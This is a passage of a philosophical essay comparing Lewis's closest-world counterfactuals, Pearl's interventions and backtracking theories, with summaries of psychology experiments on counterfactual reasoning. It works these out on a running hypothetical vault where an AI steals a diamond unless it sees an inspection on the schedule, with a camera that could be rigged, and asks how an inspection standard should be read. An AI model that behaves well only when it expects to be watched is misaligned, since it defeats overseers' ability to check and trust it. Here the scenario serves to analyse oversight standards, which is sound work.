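Pearl presents interventions as an improvement on Lewis's theory, with "principled minisurgeries" on a model replacing Lewis's "elusive" miracles, in a passage that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote. The two methods are closely similar: Lewis supposes that a law is broken just before the antecedent and lets history run on from there, while Pearl replaces one equation and solves the rest. In the case of the guard down the corridor, both methods keep the morning's events unchanged and imply that the pedestal would have been empty.

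Lewis's and Pearl's theories can still disagree about the same vault. In Lewis's theory, the visitor has to travel to the vault, so the closest world includes the hour's drive and the AI may see the car. In Pearl's, setting I = 1 puts the visitor in the vault without the drive. If the AI would see the car, Lewis's answer is "yes" and Pearl's is "no".

The number of guards can also make Pearl's procedure and Lewis's ranking give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* discuss a similar case, from the philosopher James Woodward, in which one cause acts through many routes at once. Suppose a single calendar entry would send all forty guards to look in at noon, and we ask what they would have found. Pearl's procedure sets forty variables, one for each guard, and leaves the calendar blank, so the guards find nothing. Lewis's ranking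 compares a world with forty miracles, one in each guard's brain, to a world with one miracle in a clerk's brain at 8:00. If forty small miracles add up to a big one, the clerk's world is closer, and in that world the AI sees the entry and the guards find the diamond. Pearl's answer doesn't change with the number of guards, which is a point in its favor for this purpose.

### Where the two logics agree

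These cases concern which world to look at. Whether the two theories license the same inferences is a separate question. In 1998 David Galles and Pearl claimed that acyclic causal models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's framework. In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern (2011) finds that their argument doesn't establish this, but proves a version of the claim with a different argument.

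Halpern turns an acyclic causal model into a set of possible worlds, each an assignment of values to all the variables, including the background ones. To find the closest world in which X = x, he sets X to x by intervention, leaves the background variables unchanged, and solves the equations. In the vault, the I = 1 world closest to the actual case has S = 0, A = 1, G = 0 and R = 0. Both causes of I are still 0 in that world, so it breaks the equation for I, much as Lewis's guard breaks a law of nature. Sentences whose counterfactuals have simple antecedents have the same truth value in this set of worlds as in the original model. Halpern also shows how to construct equations from suitably ordered worlds.

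The intervention reading of a vault like this one is therefore also a closeness reading, with an ordering that comes from the equations instead of from Lewis's four priorities. But not every ordering can come from equations. Suppose that if Ann had gone to a party, Ben would have gone, that if Ben had gone, Ann would have gone, and that neither went. A closeness ordering allows this, but an acyclic causal model doesn't, because at least one of the two must not depend on the other. If Ann's going doesn't depend on Ben's, then she still doesn't go when Ben is set to "went". Galles and Pearl call the principle that rules out this case reversibility.

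Loops change the picture. Halpern describes three variables in which X₂ is 1 exactly when X₁ = 1 and X₃ = 0, X₃ is 1 exactly when X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 0, and X₁ is 1 exactly when X₃ = 1 and X₂ = 0. Every intervention on this model has exactly one solution:

- Setting X₁ = 1 gives X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0.
- Setting X₂ = 1 gives X₃ = 1 and X₁ = 0.
- Setting X₃ = 1 gives X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.

No ordering of worlds can reproduce this. Suppose X₁ = 1 in a closest world where at least one of the variables is 1. Then this is also a closest world with X₁ = 1, so X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0 in it. But it is then a closest world with X₂ = 1 too, so X₃ = 1, which is a contradiction. Starting from X₂ or X₃ leads to the same contradiction. Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside an axiom about "or" in antecedents, which their language couldn't express. Halpern points out that a proof can need "or" in its intermediate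 steps even if "or" doesn't appear in its premises or conclusion.

Halpern knows of no interesting real situation with this structure, and suspects that adding times to the variables would remove most apparent loops. Adding times also removes the loop when inspectors and the AI respond to each other's conduct. Monday's inspection can affect Tuesday's theft, which can affect Wednesday's inspection, without any variable depending on itself.

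*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines causation without using causal models. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both are true, there is some further truth C such that B would have been false had A been false and C true, and no statement weaker than A meets these conditions. The definition needs only a theory of counterfactuals, so it works with Lewis's closest worlds. For acyclic causal models, if the statements allowed as C are chosen suitably, it agrees with the older definition by Halpern and Pearl.

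The choice of C also controls whether the past can vary. In Halpern and Pass's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. If neither of them throws in the closest world without Billy's throw, the bottle survives there, and Billy's throw wrongly counts as a cause of the breakage. Requiring C to include the actual background conditions removes that result. In the vault case, if the closest world with an inspector is one with a scheduled visit, the lack of an inspector counts as a cause of the diamond's disappearance. If the supposition adds that nothing was on the schedule, it does not. Halpern and Pass thus get both backtracking and non-backtracking answers from the same framework, so a drafter who works with closest worlds can get the intervention reading by writing the background conditions into the clause.

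### Where they part

Halpern's agreement result covers sentences that have no counterfactual inside another counterfactual and no "or" in the antecedent. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extends causal models to sentences with either feature, and two familiar rules of inference fail in the extended system.

One is modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* recounts Briggs's example, in which a captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the prisoner dies. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, then the prisoner would have died even if the captain hadn't given the order. The soldier did shoot, yet it is false that the prisoner would have died if the captain hadn't given the order, because the soldier would not have shot.

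The vault model produces the same pattern:

- If the AI had removed the diamond, then if someone had scheduled an inspection, the inspector would have found the diamond missing.
- The AI did remove the diamond.
- So if someone had scheduled an inspection, the inspector would have found the diamond missing.

To evaluate the opening sentence, we set A = 1 and then S = 1. Setting A cuts its link to the schedule, so the diamond stays missing and the sentence is true. To evaluate the conclusion, we set only S = 1, so the AI refrains and the conclusion is false. Setting A to the value it already had changes no fact about the day, but it changes how the AI would have responded to the schedule. Adding "given that the AI removed the diamond" to a standard can therefore reverse the answer, even though the drafter may think the phrase only restates the facts.

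This result is awkward for anyone who wants to read interventions as closest worlds in general, because modus ponens is valid in any theory that makes every world at least as close to itself as any other world is. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explores replacing nearness with a revised version of a semantics by Vann McGee. It is simpler for an inspection standard to avoid nested counterfactuals and list every variable the clause sets.

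Briggs's theory also gives up the rule that logically equivalent antecedents are interchangeable. "A human inspected" is equivalent to "a human inspected with an appointment or without one". The plain version sets I = 1, and the inspector would have found the diamond missing. The longer version requires a finding to hold both when we set I = 1 and S = 1 and when we set I = 1 and S = 0. Those settings give opposite reports, so neither finding holds. Careful lawyers add "with or without" phrases to make a rule cover every case, but here the addition leaves no answer to what the inspector would have found.

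### "Had a guard or a drone inspected"

Suppose a guard can walk in unannounced, but a drone needs a flight plan, which the AI reads. The guard alone would find the diamond missing, but an inspection by the drone, with or without the guard, would find it present because the flight plan warns the AI. What would have happened had a guard *or* a drone inspected?

Causal models originally had no answer. Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, acknowledges that the structural account excluded such antecedents while Lewis's handled them, and fills the gap with a method called imaging, which shifts probability from one possible world to another. Other extensions disagree about this case:

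- For Briggs, a finding has to hold for the guard, for the drone and for both together. It is therefore false that the inspection would have found the diamond missing, and also false that it would have found the diamond present.
- Halpern and Pass use a rule for causal models that requires only one way of making the antecedent true to lead to the finding. Both statements come out true. They call the rule somewhat ad hoc and note that it can make true a pair of counterfactuals that no closest-world structure could.
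- Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, average over the possible interventions and give more weight to those that change the model less. If the guard and the drone each have weight 1 and the double visit has weight ½, the chance of "missing" is 1 in 2.5, or 40%.

Briggs's rule also has a problem outside the vault. It lets us infer "if A, then C" from "if A or B, then C". That seems right for two switches that each turn on a light, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a counterexample. It sounds true that if Spain had joined either the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis. Briggs's rule then implies that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis, which is absurd.

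The inspection clause contains a hidden "or" even without the drone, since "a human" could be any guard, clerk or visiting jeweler. One could try to dismiss the problem by citing Halpern and Pearl's view that there are "no truly disjunctive causes once all the relevant facts are known", but Günther, who quotes it in *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, sides with those who think such causes exist. The safe course is to name one inspector and one way of getting in. If a standard has to cover several, a cautious rule based on Briggs's demand for unanimity is to answer "yes" only if every listed inspector would have found the diamond.

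### Whose model?

Merging two variables can turn a "no" into a "yes", which raises the question of what makes one model the right one. Briggs mentions the philosopher Ned Hall's view that causal models are useful for representing counterfactuals we already understand, but don't supply truth conditions for all of them. The equation for A seems to support this view, because it amounts to the claim that the AI would have left the diamond alone if a visit had been on the schedule, which is itself a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the question of whether structural equations have a meaning independent of counterfactuals among the open challenges to the approach.

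This objection has more force against a philosophical analysis than against a standard. Operators can test the equation for A by scheduling some inspections, making others without notice, and comparing what they find. The comparison is evidence about the AI's policy, at least if the AI doesn't behave differently under test. The standard also needs only a model in which "a person is looking at the pedestal" is separate from everything that could warn the AI, not the one true model. Anyone who disputes an answer can argue about whether the published list of variables meets that condition. No one will ever be able to prove the list complete, though. If the AI can hear footsteps and the model has no variable for them, for example, the model is wrong about what the AI knows.

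### Fisher's objection

Fisher (2017), in *Causal counterfactuals are not interventionist counterfactuals*, criticizes the step of cutting the antecedent off from its causes. Fisher calls a theory strictly interventionistic if evaluating a counterfactual always requires making the variables in its antecedent independent of their parents, the variables that directly determine them. Most well-known causal-model theories are strictly interventionistic, and Fisher argues that a class of counterexamples shows the limits of such theories. Fisher also offers a way to resist Briggs's counterexample to modus ponens.

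A strict theory can go wrong when the antecedent is about a causal link. "Had the schedule brought a human into the vault" mentions both S and I, so a strict theory sets each of them to 1 and thereby cuts the link between them. The person is in the vault and the entry is on the calendar, but the entry didn't bring the person in, so the antecedent is false in the model that should make it true. A better method sets only S and computes I from its unchanged equation. "Had a human been in the vault at noon" doesn't specify what brought the human there, so an intervention on I avoids this problem.

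A defender of interventions can concede that some causal counterfactuals need their links intact and still use the strict procedure for questions that require it. Fisher's companion paper, *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows* (2017), supports a mixed approach. It argues that Lewis's theory handles law-breaking antecedents well but backtracking badly, and that Eric Hiddleston's causal-model theory has the opposite strengths. Fisher starts from Hiddleston's theory and adds "minimally-illegal models" for cases in which a law must be broken.

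## Reading the clause by changing what came before

Small miracles and interventions both put a person in the vault by breaking a rule. Backtracking keeps every equation and supposes that something earlier was different. Lewis thought backtracking departed from how people ordinarily use counterfactuals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treat it as a second, equally legitimate kind of reasoning and give what they believe is its first general definition in causal models.

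### A distribution over alternative backgrounds

In their linear example (X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z, with U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1), setting Y to 3 by intervention gave Z = 3. If the equation for Y stays in force, Y can be 3 only if X or U_Y was different, and there are endless ways to arrange that. Here are three:

- Raise U_Y to 2 and leave U_X alone. Then X = 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.
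- Raise U_X to 2 and leave U_Y alone. Then X = 2 and Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.
- Raise both to 1.5. Then X = 1.5 and Z = 1.5 + 3 − 1 = 3.5.

To choose among these, we need to know which differences are cheap. Von Kügelgen and colleagues supply this with a probability distribution P_B(u* | u), the *backtracking conditional*. For each actual background u, it specifies how plausible each alternative background u* is. Let z be the evidence about the actual day, x* the antecedent and y* a possible finding. Then

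P_B(y* | x*, z) = N / D,

where D adds up P(u) × P_B(u* | u) over all pairs in which u produces the evidence z and u* produces the antecedent x*, and N adds up the same products over only those pairs in which u* also produces y*.

The calculation has three steps:

1. *Cross-world abduction.* Keep the pairs (u, u*) that fit both the evidence and the antecedent, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
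2. *Marginalization.* Add up over the actual backgrounds u, which leaves a distribution over the alternatives u*.
3. *Prediction.* Solve the original equations for each u*.

In the linear example, von Kügelgen and colleagues use bell curves centered on the actual values. Let r be the variance allowed to U_X divided by the variance allowed to U_Y. The average answer for Z is then 3 + r/(1 + r). It is 3.5 if the two variances are equal, close to 3 if U_X's is much smaller, and close to 4 if U_Y's is much smaller. They also suggest some sensible properties for the distribution, such as making the actual background the most likely one, but these don't determine r.

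### The chance that the inspector reports a diamond

In the actual case, nobody scheduled a visit, nobody walked in, and the AI took the diamond (U_S = 0, U_I = 0, U_T = 1). Suppose that in the alternative U_S flips to 1 with probability 0.09 and U_I flips to 1 with probability 0.01, independently, while U_T stays at 1. The possibilities are:

| U_S | U_I | Probability | Inspector's report |
|---|---|---|---|
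| 0 | 0 | 0.9009 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0091 | missing |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0891 | present |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0009 | present |

The antecedent rules out the top row. The other three rows have a total probability of 0.0991, which includes a probability of 0.09 that the inspector reports a diamond. So the chance that a human would have found the diamond is 0.09 / 0.0991, or about 91%, even though the diamond is gone. The figure is high because, given how people get into this vault, an inspector would most likely have had an appointment, and the AI behaves when it sees an appointment.

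The figure falls as unannounced visits become easier to imagine:

| Probability that U_I flips | Chance that the inspector reports a diamond |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 17% |
| 1 | 9% |

Even when an unannounced visit is certain, 9% remains, because somebody may have scheduled a visit as well.

A stronger preference for backgrounds like the actual one would not bring the answer back to "missing". An earlier model by Lucas and Kemp, which von Kügelgen and colleagues describe, lets each background variable keep its actual value with probability s and otherwise redraws it from its usual frequencies. Suppose people schedule inspections on 10% of days and walk in unannounced on 1%, and U_T stays at 1. With s = 0, which ignores what actually happened, the chance of a diamond is 92%, the same as in the record of past inspections. As s approaches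 1, the chance falls only to 91%, because a scheduled inspection and an unannounced visit each require one change to the background, so a higher s makes both rarer by about the same factor.

The operators can't settle the matter by collecting data either. They can count how often people schedule visits, but that count doesn't determine which alternative day to pair with today. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, show how much depends on the pairing. They trained a classifier to predict high incomes from census data, then asked how often people it had turned down would have had at least a bachelor's degree if the decision had been favorable. In 16 of 18 setups, knowing only the separate distributions of actual and alternative cases wasn't enough to rule out any answer between 0% and 100%. Whoever sets the flip probabilities in a vault standard therefore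 largely determines the answer.

### Limiting what may change

De Aguas and Jullum's own proposal is to specify a *scope*, the set of background variables that may differ, and to hold the rest at their actual values. For the vault, the choice of scope matters more than any of the probabilities:

| Variables in scope | How the inspector gets in | Report |
|---|---|---|
| U_I | Walks in unannounced | missing |
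| U_S | Has an appointment | present |
| U_S and U_I | Either way | present, with probability 91% |
| U_T | No way in | no answer |

A scope containing only U_I gives the same answer as setting I = 1 by intervention, but it is more practical because it describes a visit that the operators could actually stage.

A scope that is too wide lets in irrelevant differences. Suppose U_T may change along with U_I and has a 20% chance of becoming 0. The unannounced inspector then reports a diamond 20% of the time. In those cases the AI had no motive or no means to steal, which has nothing to do with how the inspector got in. De Aguas and Jullum raise the same objection to unrestricted backtracking in the linear example, where U_Z may vary even though Y can reach 3 without U_Z changing.

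Even when a background variable is held fixed, the variables downstream of it can change. In the census example, de Aguas and Jullum let only the background input to education vary. Among the alternatives that got a favorable decision, weekly working hours still rose with an average probability of 77%, because hours depend on education in their model. In the vault, holding U_T at 1 preserves the AI's motive and means, but A still changes from 1 to 0 when the schedule changes.

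Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that backtracking always has a solution that matches the intervention in invertible models, those in which the observed values determine the background exactly. Each variable has its own background input, which can be adjusted to produce the change. In the actual case, U_I is that input for I. If the site admitted nobody without an appointment, the equation would be I = S, with no U_I, and the only way to get a person into the vault without breaking that equation would be to schedule a visit. Backtracking would then give "present" with certainty.

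Two other recent methods try to choose the alternative background by a rule. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, start from the backgrounds the evidence leaves possible and move each one the shortest distance that makes the antecedent true. A clear benefit in the vault is that a labeler who gives U_T = 1 a probability of 30% still gives it 30% afterward, since changing U_T only adds distance. But flipping U_S and flipping U_I are equally short moves, so the rule permits any mixture of the two, and the chance of a diamond on a day of theft can be anything from 0% to 100%. Liu and colleagues also offer a version in which the background variables must stay independent of one another. Guaranteeing an inspection then requires making one of the two flips certain, which rules out mixtures but doesn't determine which flip to choose.

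Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, backtrack only when an intervention would produce an unrealistic scenario. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. To work out what would have happened if Tom had not fallen, they suppose that the bus slowed down gradually, because he could hardly have stayed on his feet when it braked suddenly. They minimize the change to the antecedent's variable and its causes, while requiring a minimum level of "naturalness" based on how often such values occur. They avoid unrealistic scenarios because models are unreliable about situations unlike any in their training data.

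For the vault, this method gives the same answer as the intervention as long as an unscheduled inspection counts as natural enough. If inspections happen on 1% of days with none scheduled, a threshold just below 1% gives "missing" and one just above gives "present". Surprise inspections are rare in most buildings, so a rule that favors common events will tend to choose an inspection the AI knew about.

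### What the solved model leaves out

The backtracking formula uses the equations only to find which values each background produces. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that if two models give the same values for every background, they give the same answer to every backtracking question, even if their causal arrows differ. In their example, X causes Y in one model, Y causes X in another, and a background variable U causes both in a third. X and Y equal U in all three, so no backtracking counterfactual can distinguish the models.

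In an example from Liu and colleagues, a stop signal has halted two production lines. Would the second line have kept running if the first had? Under intervention the answer is no, because the signal is still on and stops the second line. Under backtracking the answer is yes, because the first line could have kept running only if there had been no signal. If engineers rewired the second line so that it stops whenever the first one does, the answer under intervention would change to yes, and the answer under backtracking would still be yes.

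The vault's camera has the same problem, since a rigged camera with the equation C = 1 would give the same values as a working one in every context. We can still distinguish the two by intervening. If we set G = 0 on a day when the AI has no motive to steal, the working camera shows an empty pedestal, while the rigged camera still shows the diamond. The diamond is therefore the reason for the picture only in the vault with the working camera.

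Backtracking treats the two vaults alike. If the other equations still hold, the diamond could have been missing only if the AI had taken it, and then the screen would have shown a diamond in either vault. So under backtracking, the picture does not depend on the diamond even when an untampered camera is pointing at it. Backtracking is therefore unsuitable for the Alignment Research Center's question of whether a diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

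It is also unsuitable for deciding what to change. Suppose the AI overhears the phone call booking the visit instead of reading the calendar. The table of contexts stays the same, but hiding the calendar would now achieve nothing.

Backtracking needs only the solved model. Because ordinary data are rarely enough to determine the full set of equations, von Kügelgen and colleagues expect backtracking answers to be easier to work out from data. However, someone still has to choose the backtracking conditional.

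### Hiddleston's theory and the mixed ones

Eric Hiddleston published a backtracking theory in 2005 that doesn't need a distribution over alternatives. As Fisher sets it out, we look for the least disruptive ways to change the values in a causal model so that the antecedent is true, while keeping every law in force. Whether a change is disruptive depends on the variable's *positive parents*, the direct causes whose actual values made the variable's actual value more likely than their new values would. A variable is a *break* if its value changes but none of its positive parents' values do. It is *intact* if it and all its positive parents keep their values.

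An alteration is minimal only if no rival alteration makes a proper subset of its breaks. It must also be the case that no rival keeps intact all the variables it does and more, counting only variables that are not effects of the antecedent. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every minimal alteration.

Hiddleston's theory handles a case that is a problem for Lewis's. Ben bets tails on a fair, indeterministic coin, which lands heads. Alice tells him that he would have won if he had bet heads, and she seems right. Fisher reports that on Lewis's theory the coin lands tails in some of the closest worlds, so Alice's remark is false. On Hiddleston's theory, a different result would be an extra break, because the toss made heads and tails equally likely, so the coin still lands heads and Ben wins.

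Hiddleston's theory gives no verdict for the vault. An unannounced visit has one break, U_I, and keeps U_S, U_T, S, A, G and C intact, while a scheduled visit has one break, U_S, and keeps only U_I and U_T intact. The theory compares these intact sets by inclusion rather than by size. Neither set contains the other, because U_I is intact only on the scheduled visit and U_S only on the unannounced one. Both alterations are therefore minimal, so it is false that a human would have found the diamond missing and also false that a human would have found it present.

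The tie disappears if we describe the same building and AI slightly differently. Hiddleston allows probabilistic laws, so we can delete U_I and write into the law for I a 1% chance that a person comes in on a day with nothing scheduled. An unannounced visit then keeps intact everything that a scheduled visit does and more, so the answer is "missing".

Keeping every law in force also causes trouble when the antecedent conflicts with the laws. "Had the camera shown an empty pedestal" conflicts with them because C = 1 in every context. The formula of von Kügelgen and colleagues then divides by zero and gives no answer. On Hiddleston's theory, every counterfactual with this antecedent is trivially true, including both "the diamond would have been there" and "the diamond would have been gone". Fisher's minimally-illegal models break the laws as little as possible and preserve as many actual values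 as possible. In these models the camera fails, and the rest of the day stays as it was, with the diamond gone.

Fisher's mixture breaks a law only if there is no lawful way to make the antecedent true, which is the reverse of what an inspection standard needs. If the AI's site admits people only by appointment, an appointment is a lawful way to make the antecedent true, and the answer is "present". The mixture would never use an intervention here, however tightly the AI controlled who came in.

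Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a more flexible mixture. They give each equation a switch, which either leaves the equation alone or forces its variable to a chosen value, and they treat the switches as extra background variables. If the switch on I forces an inspection with probability 0.01, the 91% falls to 83%. If only that switch may change, the result is Pearl's answer, "missing". *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) likewise covers ordinary and backtracking causal models in one mathematical framework. People can use these frameworks to state the choice between the readings precisely, but they still have to choose. Lee (2017), in *Hiddleston's Causal Modeling Semantics and the Distinction between Forward-Tracking and Backtracking Counterfactuals*, holds that counterfactuals are inherently ambiguous between the two readings, whereas Hiddleston claimed to explain the ambiguity away.

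### Questions that call for backtracking

Some backtracking counterfactuals are plainly true. Fisher describes a photon that travels from one point to another as fast as anything can. If it had arrived earlier, it would have set out earlier. Lewis's ranking gives the wrong result, because a small miracle that speeds up one photon preserves more of the actual past than an earlier departure does. Similarly, if the guard had been inside the vault at noon, the guard would have left the desk before noon.

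This reading is most clearly useful for diagnosis. An auditor might ask why the AI took the diamond, meaning what would have been different if it had left the diamond alone. If the equations still hold, either a visit would have been on the schedule or the AI would have lacked the motive or the means. If U_S flips with probability 0.09 and U_T with probability 0.01, there is a 91% chance that a visit would have been on the schedule. The figure is informative here because it is evidence that the AI behaves well when it expects a visit.

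The philosopher Julian Reiss, whom von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, says that historians reason in a similar way. When they ask what would have followed from a different past decision, they look for likely conditions that would have led to that decision without a miracle. Reiss also noticed that such counterfactuals can't distinguish a chain of causes from a common cause.

Most of the recent technical work has gone into one application, explaining a model's output. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what would have led to approval. The simplest method searches for the smallest change to the application that flips the decision. Fatemi and colleagues object that this method may suggest getting younger while gaining more education. Their method looks for an applicant who could exist, one whose features still obey the causal equations and who is close to the real applicant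 in both observed features and background conditions.

Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, suggests a use for the 91% itself. Peña treats the backtracking conditional as a policy for changing people's circumstances, such as a company's offer of flexible childcare, which may lead some employees to work from home. Different policies give different answers, which Peña considers an advantage because the company wants to compare the policies. A site manager could similarly read the table of flip probabilities as a forecast of what inspectors would report under different mixtures of scheduled and surprise visits.

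Peña also splits the total change in an outcome into the parts due to the treatment and to the changed circumstances. In the vault, the treatment is the inspection and the outcome is whether the diamond is there. Moving from the actual day to the alternative days with an inspection raises the chance that the diamond is there from 0% to 91%. Because I has no effect on G, the whole increase comes from supposing that somebody had scheduled a visit.

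## Finding out which reading the questioner intends

The formal theories leave the choice between an intervention and backtracking to the questioner. If a standard is supposed to capture what people mean by "had a human inspected the vault", then how people interpret such clauses is evidence about which reading to adopt. Psychologists have collected a fair amount of this evidence, mostly using small imaginary machines, and the machine they have used most often has nearly the same structure as the vault.

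### A machine shaped like the vault

The machine has four components. A makes B and C operate, and B and C make D operate. In some versions either B or C is enough for D, and in others D needs both.

Psychologists often introduce the two readings of a counterfactual with a story from Pearl. Anne signals to a firing squad, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. Either shot alone would have killed him. Would Dan have survived if Bob had not shot? If we change only Bob's action, Chuck still kills Dan. If we suppose that Bob held his fire because Anne gave no signal, then Chuck held his fire too, and Dan lives.

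On a day when the AI is ready to steal, the vault works like the version in which D needs both B and C. A is an entry on the schedule, B is the inspector's visit, C is the diamond's presence, and D is a report of "present". An entry on the schedule brings the inspector and keeps the diamond in place. On the actual day, all four are off. Asking whether a human would have found the diamond is like asking whether D would have operated if B had. The answer is "no" under intervention and "yes" under backtracking.

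In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning* (2002), an early version of work published in full in 2005, Sloman and Lagnado gave 238 Texas undergraduates the version in which either cause is enough, with events named only by letters. Some of them read it in the form "A causes B" and were told that D had occurred. In this group, 80% said that D would still have occurred if B had not, and 79% said the same of A. Most of them had changed B without changing its cause, as an intervention does.

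The rest of the 238 read the same structure in the form "if A then B", and their figures were only 57% and 36%. This matters to anyone writing a briefing for labelers, because a site manual that reads "if a visit is on the schedule, an inspector comes" may encourage people to reason backward from the inspector to the schedule more than a description of what causes what would.

### "Had failed" and "had not operated"

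Later experiments on the same structure gave more support to backtracking. In 2010 Lance Rips asked people about machines with three or four components, and their answers were closer to Hiddleston's backtracking theory than to Pearl's, though they didn't fit either well.

Edwards and Rips (2012), in *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, then varied a single phrase in the question. They showed 32 Northwestern undergraduates eight versions of the four-component machine with everything running. In half the versions of the question, students had to suppose that a component "had not operated", and in the others that it "had failed". Each student saw only one of the two phrases. An answer that another component would still have operated scored +1, "would not have" scored −1, and "might or might not have" scored 0.

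| On questions where the two theories disagree | "Had not operated" | "Had failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, first experiment | −0.27 | 0.17 |
| Average score, second experiment (32 new students) | −0.25 | 0.27 |

A positive score is closer to the intervention reading. The students' explanations followed the same pattern. When a component had something upstream of it, 65% of explanations in the "not operated" group reasoned back to its causes, compared with 32% in the "failed" group. Edwards and Rips suggest that "failed" makes people think of a fault inside the component, which is no evidence about anything upstream. But the first experiment's 0.17 was not reliably different from zero, so "failed" moved people toward the intervention reading but did not determine which reading they took.

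Sloman and Lagnado had already found a similar effect with an even simpler machine, a rocketship in which component A makes component B operate. They asked 78 Brown undergraduates whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", or if B "were prevented from operating". With the neutral phrase, 68% said yes, compared with 89% with "prevented".

The machine's reliability matters too. Edwards and Rips's students were reluctant to imagine A running without B when A *always* causes B, but willing to when A only *usually* causes B. Rips and Edwards reported the same two influences, wording and reliability, in *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2013). If this carries over to the vault, people should backtrack less at a site where guards sometimes look in unprompted than at one that admits visitors strictly by appointment.

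### Asking about the schedule first

Sloman and Lagnado's students mostly didn't backtrack, while people given neutral wording in the later machine experiments mostly did. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, in *Back on track* (2013), suspected that the order of the questions caused the difference. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the effect, D, before the cause, A. Rips and Edwards had let people answer in any order, and people tended to start with A.

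Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the later experiment with 40 people online and got very similar answers. On the machine where D needs both B and C, 24 people backtracked when they supposed that B had not operated, and only 8 answered as Pearl's theory predicts. The researchers then recruited 320 people and gave each person one machine. They controlled the order of the questions and locked each answer before showing the next question.

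| Out of 160 people in each group | Asked about A first | Asked about D first |
|---|---|---|
| All answers fit backtracking | 36 | 15 |
| All answers fit intervention | 42 | 68 |
| Neither | 82 | 77 |

When people were asked about the effect first, fewer than half as many backtracked consistently. About half of each group gave a set of answers that neither theory predicts (bottom row), so neither theory should be treated as a description of how people think. Gerstenberg and colleagues think people settle one component of a machine before considering what it implies for the next.

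One of their conditions has exactly the vault's pattern: nothing is running, D needs both B and C, and the question supposes that B had operated. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the average answer about D was 0 for the 40 people asked about A first and −0.58 for the 40 asked about D first. For the vault, people who had just considered the schedule would on average lean neither way on whether the inspector finds the diamond, while people asked directly whether the inspector finds it would lean clearly toward "missing".

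This fits the philosopher James Woodward's proposal, which von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, that backtracking suits questions about how the past would have had to differ and non-backtracking suits questions about what causes what. If a form opens with "how would the inspector have come to be there?", its first question is about the past, and the answer may carry over to the next line.

### How much of the actual day people keep

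In *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015), Lucas and Kemp tested a model with a parameter s, or *stability*, which is the chance that a background variable keeps its actual value instead of taking a fresh one. The model handles both the reading in which people would have *observed* the antecedent, so its causes may have been different, and the reading in which an *intervention* produces the antecedent and cuts its link to its causes.

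The 64 participants who passed the comprehension checks considered stories about hormones in laboratory mice. In one story, a mouse has two causally unrelated hormones, A and B, each rare in other mice. When asked to suppose that an observer had found A absent, participants gave an average confidence of 0.53 that B would still be present. When asked to suppose that a special food had prevented A, they gave 0.72. Neither figure is close to 1, even though the hormones are unrelated. In another story, A causes B and B causes C. Participants more often judged that A would still be present when a food had prevented B than when an observer had found B missing. The stability value that best fit all the experiments was 0.53.

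That number can go into the vault model. If visits are as frequent as before (scheduled on 10% of days, unannounced on 1%) and U_T stays at 1, reading "a human inspected" as an observation again gives a 91% chance that the inspector reports a diamond. Reading it as an intervention on I gives about 5%, which comes from the chance that the imagined day also has a scheduled visit.

Even when people imagine an intervention, they may also change other things about the day. Suppose the AI has both motive and means on 30% of days, and let U_T take a fresh value like the other background variables. The chance of a diamond under the intervention is then 36%, because the AI is no longer a thief on many of the imagined days. The chance would be 0% with s = 1 and 73% with s = 0.

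People differ a good deal in how much of what actually happened they keep when they judge a counterfactual. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues asked each of 47 New York University undergraduates 56 questions about hormones, wording every counterfactual as an observation. The median stability was 0.264, but a few students were above 0.75 and others were near 0. A model that ignores what actually happened gave the best fit for 21% of the students. The tested models had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average judgments, but the best of them reached only about 0.64 with an individual's counterfactual judgments. Two labelers may therefore still disagree under a standard that works for the average labeler.

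### Two switches and a light

A hallway light has a switch at each end and is on whenever the switches are in the same position. Both are up, so the light is on. Consider two claims:

- If A or B was down, the light would be off.
- If A and B were not both up, the light would be off.

The "if" clauses are logically equivalent, but *Breaking de Morgan's law in counterfactual antecedents* (Champollion, Ciardelli and Zhang, 2016) concludes from a web survey that the "or" claim can be true when the "not both" claim is false. This is probably because "not both up" makes people think of both switches being down, which would leave the light on.

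Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, also conclude that people who looked only at the smallest changes would never consider moving both switches, since that is a bigger change than moving one. As Lassiter also points out, theories based on closeness seem to predict that people ignore this case. Ciardelli and colleagues propose instead that a counterfactual divides the situation into a background, which stays fixed, and a foreground, which may vary in any way that makes the antecedent true.

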